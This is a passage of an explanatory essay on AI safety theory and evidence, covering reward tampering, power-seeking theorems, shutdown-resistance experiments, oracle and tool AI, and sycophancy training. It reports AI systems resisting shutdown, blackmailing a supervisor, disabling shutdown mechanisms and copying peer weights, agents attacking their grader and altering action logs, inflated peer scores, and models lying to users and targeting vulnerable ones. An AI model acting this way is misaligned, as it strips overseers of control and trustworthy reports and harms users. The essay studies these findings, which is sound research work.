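This is the closest publicly known case to the behaviour that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne described. The agents treated their grader as part of the world, formed hypotheses about how it worked, and ran experiments to learn more. They also went well beyond familiar tricks, and some of their projects outlasted the agents that began them. Their organized research went on for several days, which is hard to explain if reward hacking is a reflex.

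Some details nevertheless point to training. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, so they may have been rewarded for something similar before. The agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, although a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read both. METR suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about graders reading their reasoning. The agents also feared a check that OpenAI had not set up, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. This mistake is weaker evidence of training, because a rational planner could make it from the same information.

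How the agents treated one another is harder to interpret. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which an agent maximizing its own reward would not do. But recruiters looked for volunteers that had little of their budget left, or that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so the sacrifice was often small. At least one agent abandoned a risky experiment after deciding it endangered its own result. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers", an inclination that has no counterpart in AIXI's formula.

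The theorists were right that capable systems would attack the process that scores them. In the cases known so far, the mechanism looks more like Turner's than AIXI's. Training rewarded passing tests, and the systems learned to get a pass by whatever means worked. This is still worrying, because a learned drive to pass can evidently support long plans. AIXI's more extreme behaviour, taking permanent control of the reward and defending it against everyone, remains untested because no known system has had both the ability to do it and a clear opportunity.

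Turner has proposed a test that could be run without waiting for such a system. To meet it, a model from ordinary training must choose the reward without the task over the task without the reward more than 70 percent of the time, across many kinds of task, when given a clear choice. The model must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by deceiving whatever assigns it. The July agents arguably tried to influence their reward signal, but METR had no access to the main model involved, so it could not offer that model the choice.

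## Optimal policies: do most goals lead to seeking power?

AIXI would defend its reward signal because it is designed to maximize reward. Instrumental convergence is the more general argument that very different goals give an agent reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. If this is right, nearly any goal could bring an AI into conflict with people who want to turn it off.

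Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known informal versions of the claim that most goals lead to seeking power. Bostrom wrote that certain intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) lists the usual candidates for these aims, including survival, resources, information, greater intelligence and keeping one's goals unchanged. For example, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from making it want fewer, because fewer paperclips would probably result.

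Bostrom's sentence joins two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*: that something is useful for many goals, and that agents will pursue it. Money would help most people get what they want, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An argument that AI will take over requires the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

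### A fork with four end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) turns part of this argument into a theorem. The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy gets more reward.

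In a simple example, an agent can take one of two actions. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a junction, from which it can move to any of three end states and stay there. The agent wants the highest average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state it ends up in matters. Suppose we know nothing about its goal and draw the rewards of the four end states (shutdown and the other three) independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown three times in four. With 999 end states beyond the junction, it would avoid shutdown 99.9 percent of the time.

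The agent usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is only one of several outcomes it could choose, not because the example gives it a desire to survive. This also depends on the agent caring about later rewards. An agent that cared only about its next reward would compare the shutdown state with the junction, and if both rewards came from the same distribution, it would choose shutdown half the time.

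Turner and his co-authors define power as the average ability to achieve goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, with each later step's reward multiplied by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. The average is over possible reward functions. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

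The theorem doesn't require independent draws. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and another state gets it in the remaining 18. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of any other end state produces an assignment in which survival is best.

Turner and colleagues generalize this swapping argument. Suppose we can fit one set of long-run outcomes inside another by swapping the labels of some states. Then, under mild conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Being shut down is a single outcome, so it is easy to fit inside a larger set. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost that would immediately end the game, even though most of them look nothing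 like the game's real score.

Applying this to AI requires assuming that a trained system behaves like an optimal policy in a finite world whose state it can fully observe, and that every rearrangement of the rewards is equally likely. The paper acknowledges that even superhuman policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but it predicts that its main conclusions will generalize. It says that agents maximizing average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". It also conjectures, without proof, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

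### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that chooses an outcome according to some adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if every setting that makes it choose death can be rearranged into one that makes it choose survival. If each setting that leads to death can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to survival, without counting any setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the fork, n is 3. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least half the settings would lead to survival.

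Many procedures meet this condition, though a machine that chooses death whatever its setting does not. One of the paper's examples reads a number from one to six and chooses death only if the number is one. Another picks an end state at random. This second procedure isn't trying to achieve anything, so "tend to seek power" means little here. It survives more often than not because there are more ways to survive than to die.

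Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that better training methods are more retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so moving the reward elsewhere cannot make it leave. An algorithm that explores well can learn to go wherever the reward is. They thought that training agents was not yet dangerous because the agents of the time similarly could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

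### Objections to counting goals

The three-in-four result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If we replace shutdown in the fork with a Dreamland of nine end states, then nine of the twelve end states are in Dreamland, so the optimal policy goes there three times in four.

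If real agents behaved this way, engineers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they would instead see that the nine states are much the same and value them alike, then counting states is a poor guide to how they would behave, including how they would treat shutdown. A defender could reply that an agent that stays on can bring about far more outcomes that differ in ways somebody might care about. That is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about what goals are like, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

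Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on rearrangements of that goal. The fact that most rearrangements favour survival matters only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. But developers choose what to reward, and networks learn some things much more easily than others.

Tarsney partly defends the older idea. Using decision trees with a finite number of outcomes, he proves that power, suitably defined, is useful for most randomly generated goals. But he also proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power unless we know its goal. A fortune and a medical degree, for example, each make possible some things that the other does not. Tarsney thinks the argument is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would let it achieve almost any goal. The argument is therefore least useful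 for predicting the everyday choices of current systems.

Another objection is that an agent can prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to stop anyone from pressing it. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when told to. An AI with preferences like the dog's could value its work and still accept being turned off. Thornley's result shows what happens if designers fail to give an AI such preferences, but not how hard it would be to give it them.

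### Turner's verdict on his own theorems

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He blamed the belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek to maximize reward, which he had rejected in "Reward is not the optimization target". A footnote cites both of his papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments". The proofs are still valid, but Turner no longer endorsed the use he had made of them.

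His essay quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on why counting is a bad way to predict the results of training. Suppose a network is trained to add four-digit numbers on fewer than 1,000 examples. Of the functions that fit those examples, vastly more get most other sums wrong than get them all right. Counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new sums, but in practice networks learn to add, because training does not pick at random from the functions that fit the data.

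Some defenders of counting arguments replied that they meant to count settings of a network's weights, not the functions it might compute. Turner agreed that counting weight settings would be better, but said that nobody understands networks well enough to do it.

Another critic accepted that training rarely finds the optimal policy, but argued that if an AI would be dangerous even with ideal training, it would be strange for the flaws in real training to make it safe while leaving it highly capable. The critic compared this to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because of errors in the equations. The comparison is fair if we already know that the ideal agent is a good approximation to the real one. Turner's complaint was that the ideal agent might be a different kind of thing, in which case we can learn little about the real system's dangers from the ideal agent's.

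Turner's optimism was limited to models that learn mainly by predicting text, with light reinforcement learning afterwards. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on the outcomes of many different tasks, he agreed that this might be dangerous, because an AI trained to act as an agent may well become one. This limit matters more now because developers use much more reinforcement learning of this kind.

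Turner has also said that we may still learn something from the theorems about an agent that plans using its own model of the world and its own preferences. Those preferences would be whatever the network had learned, not the reward function its designers wrote. This use of the theorems is reasonable, but it requires knowing which preferences training tends to produce, and a symmetric distribution over all possible goals does not provide that information.

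### Language models facing shutdown

In the most thorough test so far, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

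When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when they told it that the request applied even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried two further clarifications on three leading models. In one, they explained that the model could allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem. In the other, they gave a reason for the shutdown, saying that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. Each change eliminated the resistance.

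Thorstad notes that the original experiment used one kind of task, in which nobody could be seriously harmed, and that most of the resistance to shutdown came from Grok 4. He considers the other models' results closer to evidence against widespread resistance. The experiment does show that a capable model can get around a shutdown script if its instructions are ambiguous.

In a 2025 test of what it called agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

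Google DeepMind re-examined findings of this kind in March 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. The researchers found that the behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the original goal. Without that emphasis, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. They also found that companies almost never use such language in their own prompts.

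A few weeks later, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported that models also protect one another. They placed seven leading models in a fictional AI company and asked them to evaluate another model's work or to manage the files containing its weights. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, and the prompts did not stress finishing the task.

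All seven models sometimes protected the other model. Some raised its scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two models had previously worked well together. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. The models protected even models that had been uncooperative, though less strongly.

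The models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials on average when there was another model to consider, and in 1 percent when there was not. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a similar effect in a controlled comparison of four models. The rate of self-preservation rose from 1 to 43 percent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the models, however, complied fully with shutdown decisions.

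### Task reasoning, imitation and confusion

These results have at least three possible explanations. A model might work out that it cannot finish its task if somebody turns it off, which is the mechanism Omohundro and Bostrom described. It might imitate a human attachment to life that it learned from text. Or it might be unsure which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

Confusion best explains why models resisted shutdown in the tests with the maths problems. Telling a model how to let the shutdown happen was enough to end the resistance, though it gave the model no new reason to stop working. A model whose goal was to finish the task or to survive would have kept resisting. Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way, since it usually resisted even when told that shutdown mattered more than the task. But it almost never resisted under the strongest instruction, so it seems to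 have been ranking its instructions badly.

The blackmail results fit task reasoning better. A model that resists in order to achieve a goal should resist less when the prompt stops insisting on the goal, and it did. But that insistence is also an instruction, so a model that ranks the goal above everything else may be trying to obey. The model may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, since a secret affair and a 5 p.m. deadline resemble the plot of a thriller. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell the model that a colleague will finish the work whether or not the model is shut down. It would then have no reason to resist for the sake of the task, but the plot and the threat to the model would stay the same.

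The DeepMind test with a replacement comes close to this. A model that cared about the task could accept being replaced by a better one, but a model strongly attached to its own existence should have resisted more when it learned that it would be wiped. It didn't, which counts against imitated self-preservation, at least in that setting.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) identify both task reasoning and imitation as sources of danger. They argue that a network trained to predict human writing may pick up human drives, including self-preservation, without its developers intending or noticing it. Training on people's approval could worsen this, because it rewards answers for their effect on the person judging them.

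The experiments on protecting other models are the best evidence for imitation. Protecting another model didn't help with the assigned task and usually meant doing that task dishonestly. The prompts also contained no rival instructions that might have confused the models. People often protect others and do more for those who have cooperated in the past. Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that if it were shut down, the other model would "lose its partner".

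This does not prove imitation. Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team does not know why the models behave this way. The paper also suggests that safety training may have given them too broad an idea of harm, which would fit Claude Haiku's open refusals. Developers could correct that idea with better examples, but correcting an imitated drive might require changing the text on which the model first trains. Neither remedy would do much about a model that resisted because it had worked out that its task required it.

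The theorem has not transferred to these systems. Their behaviour depends heavily on wording and company, and nobody has shown that it comes from goals spread evenly over all possibilities. The informal argument has held up better, though its clearest support comes from outside the shutdown tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to learn how a scorer worked so they could pass their own tests. They pursued information and access to computers because both were useful for that goal, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected.

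Those agents also kept up their plans for days, so the limitation that Turner and Tadepalli relied on in 2022 is disappearing. But survival may have mattered less to them than the standard argument assumes. Some of their projects outlasted the agents that started them, because other agents could carry on the work. When an agent has many copies, losing one often doesn't threaten its goal, so the goal gives it little reason to protect itself in particular. It has much more reason to resist a shutdown that would stop all the copies at once, but no published experiment has tested whether it would.

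## The question-answering oracle and the debate over tool AI

An AI can resist shutdown or gather resources only if it can act, so an obvious precaution is to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this idea in their 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*. They assumed that an oracle might be far more intelligent than its users and might have badly chosen goals, and asked whether people could still use it safely.

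Some of the precautions the paper reviews are physical. The keepers can isolate the computer and let it communicate only through a narrow channel, such as text on a screen. They can limit what it learns about the world, and reset it after each question so that it cannot spread a plan over many answers. They can put the same question to several oracles and compare the replies, although very intelligent oracles might coordinate without communicating. Other precautions concern the oracle's goals, such as making it indifferent to whether anyone switches it off. The paper finds weaknesses in all of these, and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but could still be dangerous.

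The main weakness of an oracle is that people have to read its answers, and a persuasive enough oracle could talk its keepers into releasing it or doing things on its behalf. Yudkowsky tried to show that this was realistic in 2002 by twice playing a boxed AI in a text conversation. Both times, the person playing the guard agreed to let him out. An oracle could also steer people without trying to escape. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists two possibilities that Bostrom raised in 2014: an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to answer questions about.

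Containment also depends on the owners continuing to want it. An oracle good enough to be worth consulting could tell someone how to build an agent, or do the planning for one. Someone would soon have a reason to connect it to systems that can act, even if the oracle never tried to escape.

### Karnofsky's map program

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that MIRI assumed any advanced AI would be an agent, and treated even an oracle as an agent locked in a box. Karnofsky expected general AI to be more like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the user the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. The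 program isn't designed to get the user to take the route, so deceiving the user would serve no purpose.

Let D be the data a program has, and let P(a, D) be the score it gives to an action a. Karnofsky's distinction is then:

tool: find the a that maximizes P(a, D), then show it to the user with an explanation

agent: find the a that maximizes P(a, D), then do it

If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can always choose to display the result. Karnofsky thought nearly all software allowed this. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidates with their scores. Karnofsky thought a general AI running as a tool would be extremely useful and far safer than an agent. He thought it might even help people work out how to make an agent safe, well enough to make MIRI's earlier work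 on the problem irrelevant.

Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. If the tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and explain why, instead of collecting them itself. Some people had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone that reckless would not slow down to apply MIRI's theories either, and that the remedy was therefore security measures against such people.

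Readers of the reprint doubted that recklessness would be needed. One listed automatic cars, trading algorithms, autopilots and pacemakers as cases where people had handed over control because a machine was faster or better. Another joked about a program that works out how to achieve peace on earth and then displays "press Enter for achieving peace", with only the crickets left two years later. The program is a tool by Karnofsky's definition because a human takes the final step, but the human does not know what that step will do.

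### What the program searches over

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that tool AI sounded simple only because Karnofsky had described it in English. Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, then reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky listed four tasks that nobody knew how to program: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding good plans without checking every possibility, and explaining the chosen plan.

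Explaining a tool's recommendation is harder than it looks. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, nobody can confirm that the protein will work by reading the sequence. The designers might therefore have the program choose whichever explanation gives the user the most accurate beliefs, but it would then be choosing words for their effect on the user. One reader imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program gets rid of it at no cost by telling the patient that death is certain and near, which leads the patient to commit suicide.

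The dispute depends on what the program's search covers:

Karnofsky's tool: argmax P(a, D), over all plans a

steering oracle: argmax U(what happens if the user reads r), over all reports r

Here U is the score the oracle gives to an outcome. Karnofsky's tool compares plans but not ways of presenting them. A program that compares reports by their consequences is an agent that acts only through words. A participant in the discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* made much the same distinction, and expected a tool's designers to separate choosing an answer from choosing how to present it.

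In the same discussion, Yudkowsky remarked that if Marcus Hutter designed a tool, it would kill Hutter just as AIXI would, because "Most math kills you, safe math is rare and hard". He did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer. His remark is right about a version of AIXI whose only output is a screen, because AIXI chooses each output for the rewards that follow, and words on a screen can lead to rewards. It doesn't apply to an argmax box, a program that scores plans on fixed data and takes no account of what the reader does next. The danger there is that the program will recommend a bad plan that scores well.

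### Why people might prefer agents

Karnofsky had also predicted that tools would be the default form of general AI. Yudkowsky pointed out that most existing software does not wait for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture automatically, because consulting a person would be more trouble than the advice is worth.

Gwern later developed this into an argument that tool AI is unstable. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to draw up a plan and a person takes another ten to review it. Making the AI infinitely fast would only double the rate of work, whereas removing the reviewer would let the rate rise as fast as the AI improves. The reviewer may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes,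 including misclicks, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

Gwern also argues that agents learn better. A program that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think will often need less data and computing than one that learns from whatever it is given. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, because an agent can match the tool by declining to act and can do better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful. It also doesn't show which kind of system is easier to build, and Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

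Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the advice a tool would give. If someone asks a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve a goal with their available resources, those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter than anyone they could hire. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool run the project, which gives its owner a good reason to hand over power even though the tool never tried to gain it.

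The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, questioned the idea that intelligence and agency increase together. Barak is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, but he is stronger than her when he drives a forklift. Strength can belong to a combination of person and machine, and Barak thought that intelligence could too. A model trained to predict text could supply the intelligence while a person, or a smaller program built on top of it, supplied the goals.

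Barak agreed that agents would be useful and that people would build them, but disagreed with Gwern about where their intelligence would come from. A model can take trillions of training steps on stored text, but it could never take that many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. Barak estimated that 99.9 percent of the computation behind a chatbot like GPT-3.5 went into prediction, and that only a light adapter turned the predictor into an assistant. Barak compared the predictor to a forklift and reasoned that if many agents can use the same one, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant AI, though not necessarily safer. A reader replied that forklifts are dangerous, citing an official estimate of 85 deaths a year in the United States.

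Barak was right about the models of 2023. They learned most of what they knew from fixed data, so Gwern's claim that agents would learn better was a poor guide to how capable AI would first arrive. Developers have since spent far more on reinforcement learning, so the 99.9 percent figure is out of date. But the forklift comparison also makes the old worry about owners more serious. If nearly all the work of building an agent goes into a predictor that is not itself an agent, anyone who has the predictor can turn it into an agent with little further work.

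### From chatbots to agents

ChatGPT could only reply in text when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Less than four months later, OpenAI announced plugins that let the model browse the web and run code. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by moving the cursor and typing. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser to carry out tasks such as shopping.

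By 2026 companies were selling agents as products. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI employee Gabriel Chua, who, in explaining the company's coding product Codex, defines an agent as "a model plus instructions and tools, wrapped in a runtime" that can carry out tasks. By then a single test could involve more than a thousand agents, as did the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

One participant in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) gave Karnofsky credit for foreseeing something like the boom in generative AI so early, but thought Gwern was winning, because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. Three years later, Gwern has clearly turned out to be right about what people would build. The main reason was economic pressure, as Gwern had argued. Owners turned their models into agents because customers wanted work done and would pay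 for it, without any oracle having to trick them.

Karnofsky was right that the calculation and the action could be separated. In Chua's definition, the model produces text and the runtime acts on it. Many coding agents let the user choose between approving each command and letting them all run. This is almost exactly Karnofsky's choice between a tool and an agent. He was wrong to think that a safer setting would remain the normal one just because it was available. He also expected that anyone who released an agent would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, but companies released agents in stages as ordinary product development and tested them along the way.

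The change did not make the systems behave like AIXI. Another commenter in the 2023 discussion observed that getting an agent built on a language model to do what its user intends was, with some caveats, about as hard as asking for it in plain English. Yudkowsky had expected that even a tool would need mathematics nobody had developed.

Some people claim that a capable AI becomes an agent even if its makers don't want it to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. It mentions OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. But the testers had given o1 a task and the means to run commands, so it was already an agent when it exceeded its instructions. The same page also says that companies are trying to build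 agents, which better explains why there are so many.

Some analysts still treat the choice between tool AI and agent AI as open. RAND, the policy research organization, has modelled the economic effects of a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI can copy itself and do tasks at least as well as people can.

### The objection from "Simulators"

Three months before ChatGPT appeared, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer known as Janus. In it, Janus argues that a model trained only to predict text is not an agent, an oracle or a tool, though it can imitate all three.

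A classic oracle is meant to give true answers, whereas a text predictor is meant to continue a document realistically, and realistic documents contain mistakes, lies and fiction. Given a question, the predictor may answer it, but it may also add more questions or turn the exchange into a story. The essay rejects "tool" for a similar reason. People can use the model to write code or draft a letter, but nobody trained it specifically for those tasks, and doing them well is not its objective.

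The model is also not an agent in the usual sense, because it has no single goal. It can write a villain's part in one sentence and the part of the detective pursuing him in the next. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite aims without sharing any of them. Janus calls the model a "simulator" and the characters it produces "simulacra". The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limits of its own capability.

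The essay argues that pretraining does not reward a model for making text easier to predict. The model only predicts passages that somebody has already written, and its own output never becomes part of the text it must predict next. This is the essay's answer to the suspicion that the model is secretly an agent whose goal is accurate prediction. Such an agent would have reason to steer conversations toward predictable text, improve itself and avoid shutdown.

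Critics accepted much of this but disliked the word "simulator". Predicting text can be harder than writing it, so a good predictor might need abilities that none of the people it imitates have. Some readers also took the essay to mean that the model contains a working replica of the world, though the essay's defenders denied this. The essay's more serious limitation is that it describes a model before developers train it further. One early reader wished it had discussed the effects of training such a model on human feedback, which OpenAI planned to do.

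Unlike pretraining, that training rewards the model for how a person or another model reacts to its replies. As in the steering oracle's formula, the score measures a report's effect on its reader, rather than the quality of a plan or the accuracy of a prediction.

### Training on user approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training does. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. The users rated its replies with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model to make the replies users liked more probable and the ones they disliked less probable.

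Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In political conversations, it learned to agree with any view, however extreme. In another setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error they could not see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, and sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip.

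At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users open to this kind of influence. The model learned to tell these users apart by clues in the user descriptions, and it behaved badly with them and normally with almost everybody else.

Suppose that the vulnerable 2 percent of users rate a harmful reply one point higher than a harmless one, and the other 98 percent rate it one point lower. Giving the harmful reply to everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while giving it only to the vulnerable users changes it by +0.02. Training can therefore favor targeting vulnerable users however few they are, provided that the model can recognize them and training can detect the gain.

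Two attempts to fix the problem had limited success. Adding standard safety examples made little difference, even when they formed up to 75 percent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to steer users away from making one, a form of deception that is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often changed little or not at all after training on user approval, and when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, they were no different from the original model's.

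The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the settings were artificial. They cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, conducted with real people, which found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its evaluators about factual and coding questions. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, and that human participants rated flattering replies more highly.

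OpenAI soon ran into the problem with a much larger audience. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which it said 500 million people then used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model tried to please users both by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

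The cause was similar to the one in the experiments. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, according to its explanation in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The warning signs were also similar to those in the experiments. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that tests before release did not catch the problem. Some human testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial liked it.

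In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and its standing instructions to the model, and to add safeguards for honesty. These remedies address what the model learned to do, and none of them involves confining it.

### Learned flattery and deliberate scheming

The oracle literature warned that an AI able only to talk could still steer the people it talked to, and this has happened. But the oracle in that literature steers people to achieve a goal outside the conversation, usually its own release. It models its keepers, works out what would persuade them, and may give honest answers for years while it waits for an opportunity. The flattering models did not need such a goal to steer people, because training reinforced replies that people liked, including some that were bad for them.

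Some evidence on this point comes from private notes that Williams and colleagues let their trained model write before it replied to a user. In the notes, the model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. It was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit, but it rarely wrote down an openly harmful motive. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding justifications for what one already wants to do. They warn that the notes may not reflect how the model chose its replies, so the absence of an explicit plot is only weak evidence that there was none. A better reason to doubt there was a plot is that training rewarded the model for conversations of one or two turns, so a longer scheme would not have been rewarded.

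The difference determines which precautions work. Resetting an oracle after every question would stop it from carrying out a plan over many conversations, but it would not stop flattery, which the model learned in training and brings to each new conversation. Isolating the computer does not help either, since the harm is in the replies themselves. Comparing several oracles fails if their developers trained them all on the same kind of approval. But developers can withdraw a flattering model and change what they reward, as OpenAI did within days. An oracle deliberately hiding its aims would be much harder to correct this way, because it would behave well whenever it expected to be tested.

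Nobody has yet demonstrated a question-answering system that steers people toward an aim of its own over many conversations. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse than with one or two. They blamed the training method and expected better methods to make manipulation more effective. A company could unintentionally create the conditions for a real test by rewarding a chatbot for how often its users return over the following months instead of how much they liked its last reply.

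## The oracle that outputs plans: does hard problem-solving require dangerous search?

Even an oracle that never tries to manipulate anyone could be dangerous if people ask it for plans, because they may carry out a plan without foreseeing its consequences. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, reconstructs an argument for this from a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. They were trying to work out what Yudkowsky meant when he said, in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that consequentialism pervades powerful problem-solving. Consequentialism here means choosing actions because they lead to a particular result, rather than the moral theory of the same name.

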